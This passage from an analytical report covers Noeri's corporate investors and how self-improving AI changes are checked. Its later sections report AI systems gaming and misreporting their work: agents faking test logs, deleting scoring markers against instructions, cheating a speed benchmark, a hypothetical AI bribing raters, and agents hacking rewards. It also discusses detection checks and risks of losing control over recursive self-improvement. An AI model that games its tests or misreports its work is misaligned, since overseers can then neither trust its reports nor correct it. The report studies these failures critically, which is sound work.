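A small stake is an option to acquire the company only in a loose sense. It gives the investor information and contacts that other bidders lack, but rarely the right to buy the rest of the company at a fixed price.

Nvidia, Cisco and Snowflake do not appear to have said publicly why they backed Noeri, and no product agreement between Noeri and any of them appears to be public. Companies usually like to announce such agreements because a well-known partner helps a startup sell. The lack of an announcement suggests that Noeri had no major agreement ready at its launch, though it could have a private one or sign one later.

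Having a corporate investor is not unusual. Corporations took part in 21.3% of American venture deals in 2025, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Corporate investors are more common in large rounds. Datahyena's *A chipmaker was in one of every eleven $100M rounds* counted 903 rounds of at least $100 million between October 2025 and September 2026, and 38% had a corporate investor.

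### Nvidia backs almost every approach

Nvidia or its venture arm, NVentures, joined 79 of those 903 rounds, more than any venture firm. Sequoia, one of the best-known venture firms, joined 75. Nvidia took part in about 67 venture rounds of all sizes in 2025, up from 12 in 2022, according to Invezz's *How Nvidia is funding the AI boom with billions in global startups* (2026).

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). By then its holdings were worth $109.7 billion, of which about $65.5 billion was mainly in private companies, according to *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (webindia123, 2026). *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026)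 gives a much higher figure of $189 billion for the money Nvidia put into AI in 2026, but that probably includes promises and other kinds of support as well as shares.

Noeri's whole round is less than 0.2% of Nvidia's private holdings, so Nvidia doesn't have to choose between rival ideas. It has also backed Recursive, though the size of its stake isn't public, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Noeri wants to help customers use those two companies' most expensive models less. Its portfolio also includes the model developers Mistral, Cohere, Thinking Machines and xAI. All of these companies need chips, so Nvidia can profit whichever approach succeeds. Its investment in Noeri is therefore very weak evidence that Noeri's approach is the right one, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the terms used for the venture firms.

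#### What Nvidia already knew

Nvidia knew more about Noeri than it knows about most startups. Choi used to lead research at Nvidia, and on Noeri's website credits that job for "a taste for risk-taking and shipping research into products". Nvidia researchers also worked on Orchestrator-8B, the small model that manages larger ones, so some of Nvidia's staff could judge Choi's work and the difficulty of the problem from their own experience.

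This gives Nvidia's decision a little more weight than its usual investment in an AI lab. It also makes early access to the founders' ideas a less convincing motive, because Nvidia had already seen some of their best ones and could continue that research without buying shares. The stake would still help Nvidia follow Choi's next work.

#### Whether Noeri would increase demand for chips

Noeri's own purchases hardly matter to Nvidia. Even if the full $110 million went to Nvidia, it would equal about two hours of the company's revenue, which was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October.

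Noeri's customers could matter more, but they may not buy more chips. The travel insurer in the earlier example cut its AI bill by 72% by sending simple emails to a small model. If its chip use fell by the same proportion, it would have to give AI about 3.6 times as much work to need as many chips as before.

Nvidia has another reason to like Noeri's vision of many businesses owning their own AI. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data centre revenue last quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Several of these companies, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips and may buy fewer from Nvidia in future, whereas an insurer or a hospital is very unlikely to design its own. Nvidia's sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses almost tripled in a year to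 $47.5 billion, so it already has good reason to help such customers use AI.

In July 2025, Nvidia and Snowflake both invested in a similar company, Reka AI, which develops models that are cheap to train and run. That round was also $110 million, at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI startup Reka AI raises $110M at $1B valuation* (2025). Reka was three years old at the time and Noeri is less than one, so Reka's valuation is a poor guide to Noeri's. But the earlier deal suggests that both investors have a lasting interest in cheaper AI.

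### Do chip makers pay for their own sales?

Many of the companies that Nvidia invests in also buy its chips, as Dina (2026), in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*, points out. Critics call this circular financing, because some of the money Nvidia invests comes back to it as revenue. Suppose Nvidia buys $20 million of shares in a startup:

1. The startup spends $12 million of the money on renting Nvidia chips from a cloud company.
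2. The cloud company spends $7.2 million of that rent on more Nvidia chips.
3. Nvidia records $7.2 million in revenue. At its gross margin of about 75%, it keeps $5.4 million after the cost of making the chips.

Nvidia has paid $20 million for the shares and earned $5.4 million back, so the shares effectively cost it $14.6 million. An ordinary venture firm would pay the full $20 million. This discount could lead Nvidia to accept a higher price or a less promising company than other investors would.

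Nvidia also benefits if the stock market values these sales like any others. The company was worth $3.7 trillion on 18 November, about eight times its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. At that ratio, $7.2 million in extra yearly sales would add about $58 million to its market value, almost three times what it invested. The gain would last only if the sales continued after the startup had spent Nvidia's money.

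James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could say Nvidia was "just generating their own demand". Kisner also warned that Nvidia is "double exposed" to a slowdown. If the startup in the example failed, Nvidia would lose both its $20 million stake and its future sales to the startup.

The criticism is weaker if the startup would have raised the same money without Nvidia. It would then have rented the same chips, so Nvidia's investment created no extra demand. This is likely for startups that are popular with investors. Noeri had five venture firms behind it and could probably have replaced Nvidia's share of the round.

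Nvidia's larger commitments are more open to the criticism. Its credit guarantees, or promises to pay a borrower's debts if the borrower can't, have reached $118 billion, including $105 billion for a single data centre project in Ohio. Few other companies could offer such a guarantee, so the project might well have been smaller or slower without it.

#### Nvidia's reply

In a November 2025 memo to Wall Street analysts, Nvidia argued that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it backed earned most of their money from other customers. The first argument has since weakened. Nvidia had invested $4.95 billion in the first nine months of that financial year, equal to about 9% of its latest quarterly revenue at the time. In the same period this year, it invested $58.1 billion, equal to 50% of its latest quarterly revenue.

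Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and now also its interim chief executive, gave a different defence on 17 November. She told analysts that suppliers sometimes need capital to expand fast enough, and that Nvidia looks "very deeply" at a customer's strength and plans before helping to finance its data centre. Careful selection should reduce Nvidia's losses, but it doesn't address the complaint about sales figures, because a sound customer can still be spending Nvidia's own money.

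#### A change of leadership

Jensen Huang, the Nvidia co-founder who designed this investment strategy, resigned as chief executive on 12 November, four days before Noeri announced its round. Nvidia almost certainly decided to invest while he was still in charge. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Kress promised the company's commitment to customers and partners would not change. Kisner expects Kress to continue the investments with "a little more conservatism".

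The Securities and Exchange Commission is also examining Nvidia's accounts, according to news reports summarised in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges. Nobody outside it knows which accounting issues are under review. The news reports focus on a change in how Nvidia discloses sales by country and don't connect the inquiry to the company's startup investments.

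These events could affect Noeri's next funding round, but not the money it has already received. Thorne (2026), in *Can Nvidia keep writing AI's checks without Jensen Huang?*, calls Nvidia "the AI industry's biggest source of capital". If Nvidia invested less, Noeri and many of its competitors would have to look for other investors at the same time.

### Snowflake stores the data that Noeri's software learns from

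Snowflake's interest is easier to explain. Businesses keep their records on its platform and pay mainly for the computing they use to search and analyse them. Software that learns from those records has to read them often, which could increase Snowflake's revenue.

Suppose the travel insurer keeps its emails, policies and staff corrections in Snowflake. Its agent handles 100,000 emails a month and looks up the policy once for each. Noeri's software also tests 50 possible changes a month, each on 5,000 old emails, which adds 250,000 lookups and brings the total to 3.5 times what it was. Snowflake would earn more from an existing customer, though the insurer's bill would probably rise much less than the number of lookups does, since looking up one policy is a small job.

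Running the software inside Snowflake could also make it easier to sell. A bank may take months to approve sending customer records to a new supplier. If the software ran where the bank already stores its data, the bank could keep its existing security rules, and Noeri could reach buyers who would otherwise turn down a company less than a year old.

Snowflake says that its investment arm looks for companies "expanding opportunities for the Data Cloud", its name for its platform. It has also planned to invest up to $100 million in startups whose applications run on it. Its other investments illustrate the distribution motive. When Snowflake invested in RelationalAI, which makes software for business decisions, it said the money would help "deepen integration" with one of its AI products. Agency, which makes an AI agent for looking after customers, developed its product on Snowflake with the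 company's technical guidance before receiving an investment, according to Snowflake's *From Startup Accelerator to Series A*.

Noeri has not announced a version of its software that runs inside Snowflake. If it releases one, distribution will be the best explanation for Snowflake's investment.

#### Where the two could compete

Snowflake and Noeri both want businesses to build AI with their products. Snowflake already sells tools for making agents that work with company data, and it released its own open-weight language model, Arctic, in 2024. It has also invested in Uniphore, which offers something close to what Noeri does. Snowflake says Uniphore lets business users deploy agents and train "domain-specific intelligence".

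Snowflake could hold the data while Noeri improves the agents. It would be harder to decide which company should keep the records of failures, corrections and tests. If Snowflake kept them, a customer could use Snowflake's own tools to analyze them and drop Noeri, but leaving them with Noeri would give Snowflake little control over some of the most valuable data about how its customers use AI.

A close partnership with Snowflake could also deter some of Noeri's potential customers. Many businesses keep their data with Snowflake's rivals, such as Databricks, and might worry that Noeri's software would work best on a platform they don't use.

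### Cisco and AI in the customer's own building

Cisco has invested in AI for several years. In June 2024 it announced a $1 billion fund for AI startups and named the model developers Cohere and Mistral and the data company Scale AI among its investments. The same year, it bought shares in CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, as CRN's *Cisco, Pure Storage Invest In Nvidia-Backed Startup CoreWeave* reported. Cisco Investments (2024) also lists four portfolio companies in a ranking of leading cybersecurity startups, along with Dremio, whose data software can run on customers' premises, in the cloud or both.

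Cisco probably did not invest in Noeri to sell more of the equipment it is best known for, which moves data between computers. Training a giant model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a model with 8 billion weights can run on one chip. Text also takes up little space. If the insurer's agent called a model ten times for each of its 100,000 monthly emails, and each call carried 20 kilobytes, the total would be 20 gigabytes a month, or roughly seven hours of high-definition video.

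Cisco has more to gain if customers run their AI on their own premises. Some hospitals, banks and government agencies don't want to send records to an outside company's model. A small open-weight model that does their work well would let them keep those records on site, but they would need servers, network equipment and security software. Cisco sells all three, including ready-made systems with Nvidia's chips. Noeri supports open-weight models, which suits these customers, but it hasn't made clear whether the software that proposes improvements can also run on their premises.

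Security may be another reason for Cisco to invest. An agent that can rewrite its own tools may gain access to files or systems its owner never meant it to reach. Cisco sells software for monitoring and protecting AI, and in 2024 it bought Robust Intelligence, a startup that tests AI models for weaknesses. Noeri's customers could buy these products, and Cisco could learn from Noeri which problems self-improving agents cause.

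Cisco might use Noeri's software itself. In 2025, Cisco released an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained for security work. Analysts would correct such a model's mistakes every day, and Noeri's software needs that kind of feedback.

Cisco and Nvidia share an interest in AI on customers' premises, but their interests can also conflict. Nvidia sells its own networking equipment. In June, it also joined a $190 million round for Upscale AI, a startup that hopes to build the network for AI as Cisco did for the early internet, according to Fortune (2026). Noeri may therefore have to be careful about what it tells each of them.

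### Research on corporate investors

Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner compared corporate and independent investors in *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (2000), using more than 30,000 investments made between 1983 and 1994. Startups with corporate backers were at least as likely to go public as those with independent backers, particularly when the startup's business was related to the investor's. Corporate investing programmes without a clear strategic focus often closed after a few deals.

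By this standard, Snowflake looks like Noeri's best match, because its product and Noeri's would work on the same data. Gompers and Lerner also found that corporations paid higher prices than other investors, but that probably matters less here because Menlo led the round.

*Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (2014), by Thomas Chemmanur, Elena Loutskina and Xuan Tian, compares companies with and without corporate backers that went public between 1980 and 2004. Those with corporate backers produced about 27% more patents in the three years before going public and about 45% more in the first four years afterwards, even though they were younger and less profitable. The researchers found a similar pattern when they matched companies that looked alike at the start. They suggest that corporations understand the technology better and are more patient with failure.

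Patient investors could help Noeri's scientific work, which may take years to make money. But matching can't remove every difference between companies, and patents are an imperfect measure of progress in AI, where researchers often publish their methods instead of patenting them.

#### The risk of teaching a competitor

A corporate investor can also copy what it learns from a startup. In *Swimming with Sharks* (2008), Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt examined when startups accept this risk, using 25 years of funding data from five American technology industries. Startups were more likely to take corporate money when they needed something that established companies were unusually able to provide, such as large sums or manufacturing. They were also more likely to take it when they could protect themselves by keeping their technology secret or waiting until it was more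 developed.

Noeri accepted three corporate investors at its launch, when a competitor could still catch up fairly easily. Its founders have published much of their research, so secrecy can protect only the newer work and the details of the product. Snowflake seems best able to copy the product because it already has the customers, the data and a team that builds AI tools.

Because five venture firms also invested in Noeri, it can refuse to share sensitive plans with a strategic investor without risking most of its funding. It could also give the three companies financial reports but no technical ones, and keep them out of board meetings. Whether it has done so isn't public.

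#### Buying the company later

Nvidia and Cisco have each invested in a company and later decided to buy it. Nvidia joined a 2023 funding round for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and recently agreed to acquire the company. Cisco invested in Isovalent, which makes networking software, then announced in 2023 that it would buy the company.

Corporations fairly often buy startups they have invested in, but these purchases have a poor record. David Benson and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied 61 leading corporate investors in *Corporate Venture Capital and the Returns to Acquiring Portfolio Companies* (2010). About a fifth of the startups these corporations bought between 1987 and 2003 were companies they had already funded. The corporations' shareholders lost money on those purchases on average, although the corporations did well when they bought other startups. One possible reason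 is that managers become too fond of companies they know well.

Customers who chose Noeri to avoid depending on a large supplier might leave if one acquired it.

### How Recursive's investors differ

Recursive's two strategic investors, Nvidia and AMD, make AI chips, and GV's owner, Alphabet, designs them too. These investors suit Recursive because it has committed most of its money to computing, so chip makers can gain from it long before it has paying customers.

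Nvidia backed both Noeri and Recursive, but Noeri also attracted Cisco and Snowflake, while Recursive attracted AMD. Cisco and Snowflake sell mainly to established organisations with their own data, networks and security rules. They would gain most if those organisations started building AI, so their investment supports Noeri's claim that it wants such organisations as customers.

The mix of investors is only modest evidence of this aim, which Noeri states openly and few people would have doubted. Cisco and Snowflake have also invested in developers of general models, so Recursive might have attracted them too if it had wanted to. The mix shows even less about whether large organisations want to buy Noeri's software. A contract with an insurer or a hospital that owned no shares in Noeri would be better evidence of that, especially if the customer renewed it after a year.

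## Who checks the changes an AI makes to itself

A hospital or insurer considering Noeri's software would also want to know what stops a bad change from reaching its patients or customers. Noeri, Recursive and Sakana check changes differently, partly because their systems produce them at very different speeds.

Dina reports that a person must approve every change at Noeri. That person can reject a change for reasons no test covers, for example because a reply to a claimant is accurate but cold.

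Recursive's system runs too many experiments for people to check each one. With 100 chips, it could finish 28,800 five-minute experiments a day. So an automatic check inside the loop looks for gains that come from luck or exploiting the scoring. People set the rewards and test environments in advance.

Sakana AI promises "verifiable safeguards from the start" and says it will publish its results, including negative ones. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the company's lab, doesn't explain who would verify the safeguards or how. They might resemble those used for the Darwin Gödel Machine, Sakana's coding agent that rewrites its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe running every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it could not alter the host computer, with strict time limits and limited network access.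 They kept an archive of every change to the code so they could trace a fault and go back to an earlier version. They also suggest giving such a system a part that it can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it.

Publishing negative results helps other laboratories learn which checks fail, though it doesn't stop a bad change. Sakana says it has seen changes that passed benchmarks and then failed in real use, and agents that found ways around their constraints.

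### How systems have cheated, and who noticed

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task it is supposed to measure. Lichtenberg reports an example that Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, gave on stage in December. In his example, a company tells an AI to improve its customer satisfaction score, and the quickest way is to build a million bots that call the hotline and give top ratings. When told that the ratings must come from real customers, the AI offers a $1,000 gift certificate for each call.

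The DGM did something similar in a real experiment. Its agents were supposed to run unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Sakana AI reports that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log instead, showing that the tests had run and passed. The agent later read the log and wrongly concluded that its changes had passed.

The researchers then asked the DGM to fix the problem, and scored it on how well it avoided faking tool use. The scoring program relied on special markers in the agent's output. Many of the DGM's solutions reduced the faking, but some removed the markers despite an explicit instruction not to, and one of these got a perfect score. The researchers caught it because the archive showed the change. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents. The search favours whatever scores well, which is enough to explain the result.

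Outsiders caught another case after Sakana announced, in February 2025, a system that it said could greatly speed up the training of AI models. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* recounts how users on the social network X tried the system, and one found that it made training three times slower. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the error to a subtle bug and said the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have been a warning. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat. The episode is a good argument for publishing, because outsiders found within days a problem that the company's own checks had missed.

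Competitors also have good reason to look for such tricks, because the tricks make a record harder to beat. In June, for example, Recursive found minor exploits in autoresearch@home's recipe and removed them before comparing results.

Even people who study AI safety can fail to predict how a system will cheat. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, for about $18,000, although the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. In a separate account of the experiment, Anthropic says the agents also hacked the reward "in ways we did not anticipate", so a list of forbidden tricks would not have been enough to stop them.

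#### Which automatic checks work

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested ways to catch AI agents cheating on programming problems. The setting made it easy to cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers directly into the program or editing the test files. The researchers tried hidden tests, an alarm for edited test files, and a language model that judged the agent's work, and checked the results against human review. The language model was very good at catching clear cases, and hidden tests added little.

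Hidden tests probably matter more when the cheating is hard to see in the code. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses real tasks hidden from the agents to analyse thousands of their attempts to speed up GPU programs and other algorithms. A judge can spot an answer copied into a program, but may need to measure a supposedly faster program's speed on real work to find that it is slower.

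A fixed test also limits how far a system can improve, because progress slows or stops once the system has learned everything the test can measure. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), doctoral student Alex Iacob calls this limit "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". Iacob's team built a system in which the evaluator evolves along with the agent, so the test keeps getting harder. This may allow more improvement, but the evaluator then needs checking too, because a changing test can drift away from what people wanted. The travel insurer in the earlier example could guard against this by keeping a set of old claims, decided by its own staff, that neither the agent nor the evaluator can alter.

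### What a human reviewer can miss

Suppose the insurer's reviewer receives 200 proposals a week, 5% of them are harmful, and the reviewer misses 2% of the harmful ones:

harmful changes approved = proposals × share harmful × share of those missed

Suppose an AI proposes 200 changes to itself each week, 5% of them are harmful, and a very good reviewer catches 98% of the harmful ones. The reviewer would still approve 200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 harmful changes a week, or about ten a year. If the AI proposed only five changes a week, the same reviewer would approve a harmful one about once every four years.

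The reviewer would probably miss a larger share of harmful proposals as the workload grew. Reviewing 200 proposals a week at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, and because 190 of them are fine, approving can become a habit. If the reviewer began to miss 10% of the other 10, about 52 harmful proposals a year would get through.

Software companies already have to decide who checks the code AI writes. The Next Web's *CodeRabbit raised $143m to read the code AI wrote* reports that the code-hosting site GitHub expects to record 14 times as many code changes this year as last. At the companies that use coding agents most, agents submit 35% of the proposed changes.

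Automatic reviewers can help. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. In a test on past changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past Anthropic's engineers and caused incidents on the Claude website. If an automatic reviewer caught a third of the harmful changes that the insurer's reviewer missed, about seven a year would get through instead of ten.

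Another approach is to test each change before a person sees it. In Salesforce's *Closing the Loop*, a person reviews a change only after it has passed three tiers of automatic evaluation, where any drop in performance stops it. This saves the reviewer time, but it may not reduce the number of harmful changes approved. Suppose the tests remove eight of the insurer's ten harmful proposals each week. If the remaining two are the subtle ones, the reviewer might miss 10% of them, again 0.2 a week.

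Salesforce judges whether its loop is working by how often reviewers have to repeat the same comment. That number can fall because the code has improved or because reviewers have stopped reading carefully. The insurer could find out which by slipping known bad changes into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

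#### Changes that are harmless alone

A reviewer who looks at changes one at a time can approve two that are harmful together. For example, one change might let the insurer's agent pay claims under $200 without asking staff, and another might let it split a long claim into separate items to process them faster. Each looks sensible, but together they let the agent pay a $900 claim in five parts without anyone seeing it. If the reviewer approves 190 changes in a week, they form almost 18,000 pairs, far too many to examine.

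#### Changes to weights

Noeri's software can also change the models themselves, and a reviewer can't read those changes the way they can read a new instruction written as a sentence. Retraining a model with 8 billion weights can alter all of them, and even a lightweight update that adds 1% as many new weights produces 80 million numbers. No one can look through them and find the one that makes the agent too generous with lost luggage.

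The reviewer is therefore approving a set of test results, which can easily leave something out. In the experiment by Hübotter and colleagues, training small models on one kind of problem slightly lowered their scores on unrelated tests. An insurer that tested its model only on claims would not have noticed such a drop.

#### Releasing changes gradually

After each change is approved, the insurer could still try it on a small share of its emails, measure the results and undo the change if they are bad.

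Suppose a harmful change spoils one reply in ten and staff take three days to notice. The insurer receives about 3,300 emails a day, so releasing the change to everyone would produce about 1,000 bad replies, while releasing it to 5% of claimants would produce about 50. A partial release limits the damage even if the reviewer can't read the change, so it is especially useful for new weights.

It works less well for rare harms. A change that causes a serious mistake once in 10,000 emails would cause such a mistake about every two months in a 5% trial. Rollback restores the old software, but it can't recover a payment or unsend a letter. Later changes may also depend on the one the insurer wants to remove.

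The insurer also can't test 200 changes a week this way. It takes about 1,100 replies from each version to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one, and the insurer gets about 23,000 emails a week, enough for around 20 versions. To test more, it would have to try several changes on the same emails. The best safeguard may be to have the software propose fewer changes so the insurer can test each one properly.

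### Should the companies slow down?

The insurer can always turn its loop off, but there is a wider dispute about whether a laboratory could do the same with an AI that builds its own successors.

Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, which Anthropic considers the likely next step, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people still choose the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI builds its successors with little human help. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could then compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

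For example, suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000 and each successor misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the model that built it. After ten generations, the rate would be 58 in 10,000. Checks would have to remove a third of the misbehaviour in every generation to keep the rate from rising. Anthropic also says the opposite could happen, with models aligned well enough to find better safety methods, or wise enough to stop.

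Anthropic therefore wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. In the essay, it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) overstates this position in its headline, which says that the company "urges a global pause".

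A joint pause would require several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The hardest part would be verifying that they had all stopped, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company leads.

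Even voluntary outside checks have limits. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a November report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. But Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public version because it might help competitors.

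#### Socher's reasons for calm

Socher does not expect a catastrophe. One reason, Lichtenberg reports, is that self-improvement still needs computing power, and even a factory of robots that build robots would need supplies. Socher also complains that disaster stories feature very inventive attackers but defenders with no imagination.

The need for supplies is a good argument against stories of robot armies appearing overnight, but a weaker one against the risk of harm through software, which needs no new factories. Socher concedes this about hacking, saying that an AI told to hack will get better and better at it, "and that is a major issue".

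His second reason is the profit motive. Even a company that has spent billions on an AI will turn it off if it is badly misaligned, because customers won't want it. This should work well when the fault is obvious. But in Socher's own story about the hotline, the AI would at first get excellent ratings, so the company would have no reason to turn it off. Lichtenberg adds that the argument holds only if the AI can be turned off.

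Socher also argues that a pause would keep the leading companies ahead, and he doubts that other countries would slow down before they were winning. Anthropic agrees that a badly designed slowdown could help the least cautious developers, so the two differ mainly on whether a verified slowdown is possible. Both have something to gain from their positions, since a pause could protect Anthropic's lead, while Recursive still has to catch up.

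Recursive co-founder Jeff Clune is much more worried than Socher. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune describes losing sleep over the dangers and gives three reasons for continuing. He argues that the benefits, such as curing diseases, probably outweigh the risks, and that careful people should take part because someone will build self-improving AI anyway. He also argues that the same methods can make AI safer, for instance by automatically searching for a model's weaknesses so that developers can fix them.

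The second of these is the most doubtful. One researcher who stays away may change little, but if every laboratory reasons this way, their combined work helps make the outcome inevitable. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose making AI better at doing research with people instead. They expect this to be safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves by itself.

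Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the danger may be less likely than most people assume. An AI able to build a more capable successor would have reason to fear it, just as people have reason to fear AI more capable than they are. This fear could hold back an AI with goals of its own, but it offers little reassurance about a system like the DGM, whose designers built it to keep rewriting itself. Salib concludes that regulators should put more effort into AI's other risks.

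#### Which arguments apply to Noeri

| Argument | Tuning one company's AI | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The system may cheat on its tests | Applies | Applies |
| Faults may compound over generations (Anthropic) | Applies weakly, if the company keeps retraining the same model | Applies |
| Laboratories need a verified way to pause (Anthropic) | Doesn't apply, because the customer can stop its own loop | Applies |
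| Computing power and supplies limit the speed (Socher) | Matters little, because tuning needs few chips | Applies, but doesn't prevent harm through software |
| Owners will turn off a bad AI (Socher) | Applies strongly | Applies if the fault is visible and the AI can still be turned off |
| A pause favours the leaders (Socher) | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Someone will build it anyway (Clune) | Doesn't apply | Applies |
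| An AI may fear its successor (Salib) | Doesn't apply | Applies if the AI has goals of its own |

Socher's argument about the profit motive fits Noeri's customers better than his own company, Recursive. An insurer whose agent starts approving bad claims loses money, can find out why from its own records, and can go back to an earlier version. If Recursive found a serious fault in a model that had already helped build three successors, it would have to check all three, perhaps with tools the faulty model had written.
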